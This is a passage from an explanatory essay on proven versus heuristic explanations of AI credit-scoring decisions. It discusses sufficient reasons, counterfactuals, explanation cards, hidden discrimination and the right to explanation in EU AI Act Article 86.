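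Checking the proof requires access to the model, which banks rarely give to customers. The proof therefore protects applicants mainly when an auditor, a regulator or a court's expert checks it. That person must also confirm that the bank made its decision with the same model.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists seven flaws that can make an explanation harmful and illustrates them with credit scoring. A proof helps with some of these flaws.

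| Flaw | Example | Does a proven, subset-minimal reason avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | It cites stable employment, which the model doesn't use | Yes, if all inputs count as possible |
| Unstable | Two runs of SHAP name different features | Yes, if the program always tries features in the same order |
| Irrelevant | It cites every feature, though most had no effect | Partly, because it leaves out features it doesn't need |
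| Incoherent | A lay customer receives SHAP values | No |
| Unnecessary | It lists 100 features, though $200 more income would have been enough | No, but the minimum change would |
| Revealing | It gives away the bank's income threshold of $3,000 | No |
| Cherry-picked | It mentions income but hides the effect of gender | No |

Exactness can make the "revealing" flaw worse. The nearest counterfactual lies right at the bank's threshold, so the applicant learns where the threshold is. A rough search might suggest an income of $3,400, which would leave the applicant unsure of the exact threshold.

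### The best answer or a true one

Artelt and colleagues question whether it makes sense to ask for explanations that are hard both to compute and to approximate. They note that heuristic searches often get stuck in local minima but still return useful counterfactuals. They therefore want researchers to study average cases and looser definitions. But they accept that some applications need exact answers, and conclude that their developers cannot use every type of model.

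Counterfactuals lose little without a guarantee that the change is the smallest possible, because a single run of the model confirms that the decision changes. If the bank tells applicant C to get an income and a permanent contract when a smaller change would have been enough, C makes an unnecessary effort but still gets the loan, as the bank said.

A sufficient reason is different, because without a proof it may be false. But a program can guarantee that a reason is sufficient without finding the shortest one, as FAME did when it explained decisions of traffic sign classifiers in seconds. So the objection about computing time applies mostly to finding the best explanation rather than a correct one.

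Some statements require the full computation, such as a security engineer's certificate that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's decision, or a bank's statement that no change an applicant could make would reverse the decision.

No current solver can provide an exact explanation for a whole large language model. People who think a wrong explanation is worse than none therefore have to choose a different model for high-stakes decisions. Rudin argued for this choice in a 2019 paper that Afroogh and colleagues cite.

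### When one odd input makes the reason longer

An exact reason has to rule out every exception, however unlikely. In the linear model with 1,000 features, fixing one feature almost always preserved the decision, but an exact reason had to fix 251. Most readers would learn more from that one feature than from the full list.

An explanation can instead allow a small share of exceptions. Suppose 10,000 applicants match a 0.95-sufficient reason for a rejection. If they resemble random completions, the bank may have approved up to about 500 of them. A rejected applicant could fairly ask how the approved applicants differed, and would not find the answer in the explanation.

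Another reply is to ignore inputs that cannot occur, but the guarantee is then only as good as the description of what can occur.

Whether it is acceptable for a guarantee to leave out some inputs depends on who chooses them. Most loan applicants have ordinary combinations of features, so leaving out a few strange ones matters little. An attacker looks for the strange ones, so a guarantee that leaves them out is of little use to a security engineer.

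### Can people use the answer?

Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, accept that logical explanations are valid and complete, but argue that people may be unable to understand them or even write them down. In their view, someone asks "why?" because the decision surprised them, and a good explanation corrects the belief that led to the surprise. The person may not have known that a feature mattered, or may have been wrong about what value it needed.

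They prefer counterfactuals, which are shorter because they leave out everything that has to stay the same. In their example, a woman who earns €50,000 would have got a loan with €100,000. She would not have got it with €100,000 and a conviction for financial fraud, but she would have if a court had then overturned the conviction and she had received a medal. The loan rule behaves in the same way for applicant C:

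| Change to C | New instance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| gain an income | (1,0,1,1) | 5 | approve |
| gain an income, lose the clean record | (1,0,0,1) | 4 | reject |
| gain an income and a contract, lose the clean record | (1,1,0,1) | 6 | approve |

"You would be approved if you had an income" is therefore true only if nothing else changes for the worse. Asher and colleagues show that running the deletion procedure on the altered instance recovers the missing conditions. For C with an income, the result is {1,3,4}, so C is certain to be approved with an income, a clean record and savings. The exact explanation is longer than the counterfactual because it includes the clean record and savings, which C has to keep.

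Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell doubt that a meaningful account of a complex model's logic could ever be simple enough for people to understand. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), they note that human working memory holds around seven items. The smallest sufficient reasons on the German credit data, which average 6.3 features, would just about fit within that limit, but an image classifier's reasons with over a hundred pixels would not. Amgoud and Cooper note that people prefer short explanations, and they count the number of explanations as well as the length of each, so two short reasons may be harder to take in than a single longer one.

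A simple explanation can be incomplete and still true, so Afroogh and colleagues' argument is too strong as a general rule. They claim that faithful explanations of complex models overload the reader and that simple ones are inevitably incomplete or false. The three white pixels that made a network label an image as 0 are a short and correct explanation of that label. But someone who knows about those pixels still has little idea how the network recognises a 0, which supports the worry about simple explanations.

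Even when the explanation is too long to read, an exact method is useful because it can prove that no sufficient reason has seven or fewer features. The bank can then admit that the decision has no short explanation. LIME can't show this, because it returns seven features whenever a user asks for seven.

Experiments with users give reason for caution about explanations of any kind. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians received advice with explanations from a biased AI system, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. In another study, people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content. When the AI was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

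*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues in which lay users found *regional* counterfactuals easier to understand. These give a range of values that would change the decision.

These studies don't isolate the effect of a proof, so they can't show whether people make better decisions with exact explanations than with heuristic ones. But they do suggest that if people treat any explanation as a sign of competence, calling one "proven" could make them trust the decision even more. The proof only shows which features settled the decision, not that it was right.

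### Who picks the explanation?

Applicant A has two subset-minimal sufficient reasons, and one image of a digit had hundreds of billions. Proving that a reason is correct does not stop the bank from choosing whichever correct reason it prefers.

Asher and colleagues call a decision *overdetermined* if at least two different minimal changes would alter it. The woman who would have got the loan with €100,000 might also have got it with her actual salary if she were a man. The bank could then truthfully mention her salary and leave out her sex. In a similar example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a customer that she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller, but intentionally doesn't tell her that being male would also have been enough.

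In the second example, the minimum change query would have exposed the bank, because the gender counterfactual changes one feature, while the bank's answer changes three. The query does not help in the first example, where each counterfactual changes a single feature. Well-meant advice can also hide discrimination. Programs that recommend changes often freeze features such as age and gender, since nobody can act on advice to change them, but this removes the counterfactual that would have revealed the bias. A bank that wants to offer useful advice and check for discrimination therefore has to run two different queries.

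Asher and colleagues would require the bank to give a *set* of counterfactuals that corrects the customer's mistaken belief and reveals every prejudicial factor that affected her. They model the exchange as a game in which the customer questions the bank, which may not want to cooperate.

Exact methods are well suited to such questioning. A solver can look for a sufficient reason that differs from the one the bank gave, or prove that no change to the protected features alone would have altered the decision. But the proof covers only those features. Asher and colleagues point out that a prejudicial factor can be hidden in a combination of other features. For example, a model that never receives the customer's gender may still use career breaks and part-time work, which together could identify many of the women, and a query about gender would not detect this.

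### What a proof about the model leaves open

Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not credit-worthy?" Every query in this field answers the first question. Under the loan rule, C's missing income is enough to guarantee rejection, whether or not people without an income are worse at repaying loans.

How much this matters depends on the decision. If the bank follows its model, the model determines who gets a loan, so C mainly needs to know how the model works. A medical model only predicts an illness. A doctor may learn that the prediction would change if a patient had lower blood pressure, but this does not show that lowering it would prevent the illness. Causes can also matter for a loan, because changing one feature may change others. If C has to move to take a job, the move may use up C's savings, and C's score would then be 4.

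Afroogh and colleagues describe a subtler misreading of an explanation. A model that predicts loan defaults may use a person's age only to remove the effect of age from other, more informative features. Age then affects the model's decisions even though it is statistically unrelated to default. A sufficient reason could correctly include age, and a reader could wrongly conclude that people of that age tend to default.

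An exact guarantee also doesn't establish fairness. A proof that applicants without an income can never get a loan is valid whether or not that rule is fair, though critics can use it to identify exactly what to object to.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that explainable AI contradicts itself. Their argument concerns methods that explain an opaque model M₁ through a second model M₂, as LIME does with its linear score. If M₂ matches M₁ completely and faithfully, M₁ was already interpretable and needed no explanation. If it doesn't, someone needs a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on forever.

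A query about the model itself, M₁, involves no second model, M₂. The statement "income, record and savings settle B's approval" is an entirely correct claim about M₁, although it is incomplete because it doesn't explain why the bank rejected C. The paradox depends on treating incomplete accounts like unfaithful ones, as if both needed a further explanation. This statement needs no further model because a proof connects it to M₁.

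Even using a second model need not lead to an infinite regress. The smaller network that Bassan and colleagues use to speed up verification is an incomplete substitute for the original, but any reason that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. The paradox therefore does not affect exact queries, although Afroogh and colleagues' points about overloaded readers and the difference between the model and the world still apply to them.

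### Between a guess and a full proof

Exact and heuristic methods can be combined by having a heuristic propose a set of features and a solver check it. On the German credit data, the deletion procedure makes 21 checks, one for each feature. If a heuristic proposes six features, one check determines whether they settle the decision, and six more, each leaving out one of the six, determine whether the set is subset-minimal. If the set fails, the deletion procedure can repair it. The number of checks saved depends on how often the heuristic is right. On that data, all three methods in the audit were right less than half the time.

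Developers can also choose a model whose decisions take little computation to explain, such as a small decision tree or an additive model. In experiments by Refaeli and colleagues, limiting the interactions between features reduced accuracy only slightly. Only those who build the model have this option, so a bank that buys its scoring system from a supplier may have no say in the choice.

Günther and colleagues propose *explanation cards*, which accompany an explanation and list what a reader may conclude from it. In their example, a bank rejects a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year and save the extra money for two years. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns more, and that having more than $14,000 would not hurt. She might also assume that the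 bank would give similar people the same advice. A complicated model can violate any of these assumptions even if the counterfactual is correct.

A card for a decision tree trained on German credit data shows how this could work. Its advice to the applicant is to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. The advice remains valid as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might. Similar applicants younger than 26.5 would get the same advice.

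Such a card is based on a *region of stability*, a range of values for each feature within which the new decision is guaranteed. For yes/no features, this amounts to a sufficient reason for the new decision. Applicant C's card could read: "If you get an income, you will be approved as long as you keep your clean record and savings, with or without a permanent contract." The deletion procedure above produced the same conditions.

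Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual provides no reliable information about the model's behaviour unless it has a region of stability around the original or the altered instance. A counterfactual with such a region is informative, but the region may be tiny, so the card has to give its size.

Their card for SHAP has a more modest basis. They describe a doctor who sees that a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22, and that older patients have higher values. The doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. In one of their examples the predicted risk falls instead, because changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features. The card therefore varies the age of each of 50 similar patients and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the two are far apart, the doctor knows not to draw that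 conclusion.

Explanation cards don't avoid the computation that exactness requires. A region of stability is easy to find for a decision tree, but finding one for a neural network requires a verifier. Günther and colleagues also leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce misunderstandings.

### What the law asks for

*Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring is among the high-risk uses. Applicant C could therefore ask for an explanation, while A and B, whose applications succeeded, would probably have no claim.

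It is not entirely clear when the right took effect. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the date in the original law. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The amended timetable, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, delays the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, says the amendments don't change the dates of obligations that they don't specifically address.

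The right therefore appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, so a bank could argue that it does not have to give explanations under Article 86 until December 2027.

C would be entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Queries about the model can't explain the system's role, which depends on matters such as whether a loan officer may overrule the score. A sufficient reason is the closest match to the main elements of the decision, and in C's case it is a single fact, the missing income. A minimum change would tell C what to do next, which is useful, but the article doesn't require it. A sufficient reason with 500 features would hardly be clear, even if it were exact.

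Article 86 does not require a proof, a shortest explanation or any particular method. A bank could try to comply by giving a heuristic explanation, but one that names the wrong features seems unlikely to be meaningful.

Article 86 covers only cases where no other EU law already provides the same right, so other EU law may apply first. Günther and colleagues note that the General Data Protection Regulation requires some form of explanation for fully automated decisions, and cite a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. They suggest that explanation cards could help companies that supply AI systems meet a separate duty under Article 13 to enable their customers to interpret a system's output. That duty applies to credit scoring from December 2027.

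European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards for high-risk systems, and a company that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law. Artelt and colleagues warn that the difficulty of computing explanations could affect whether such rules are feasible. A standard that required the shortest sufficient reason would be impossible to meet for many neural networks, but if it required only a correct one, a bank with a small tabular model could comply in seconds.
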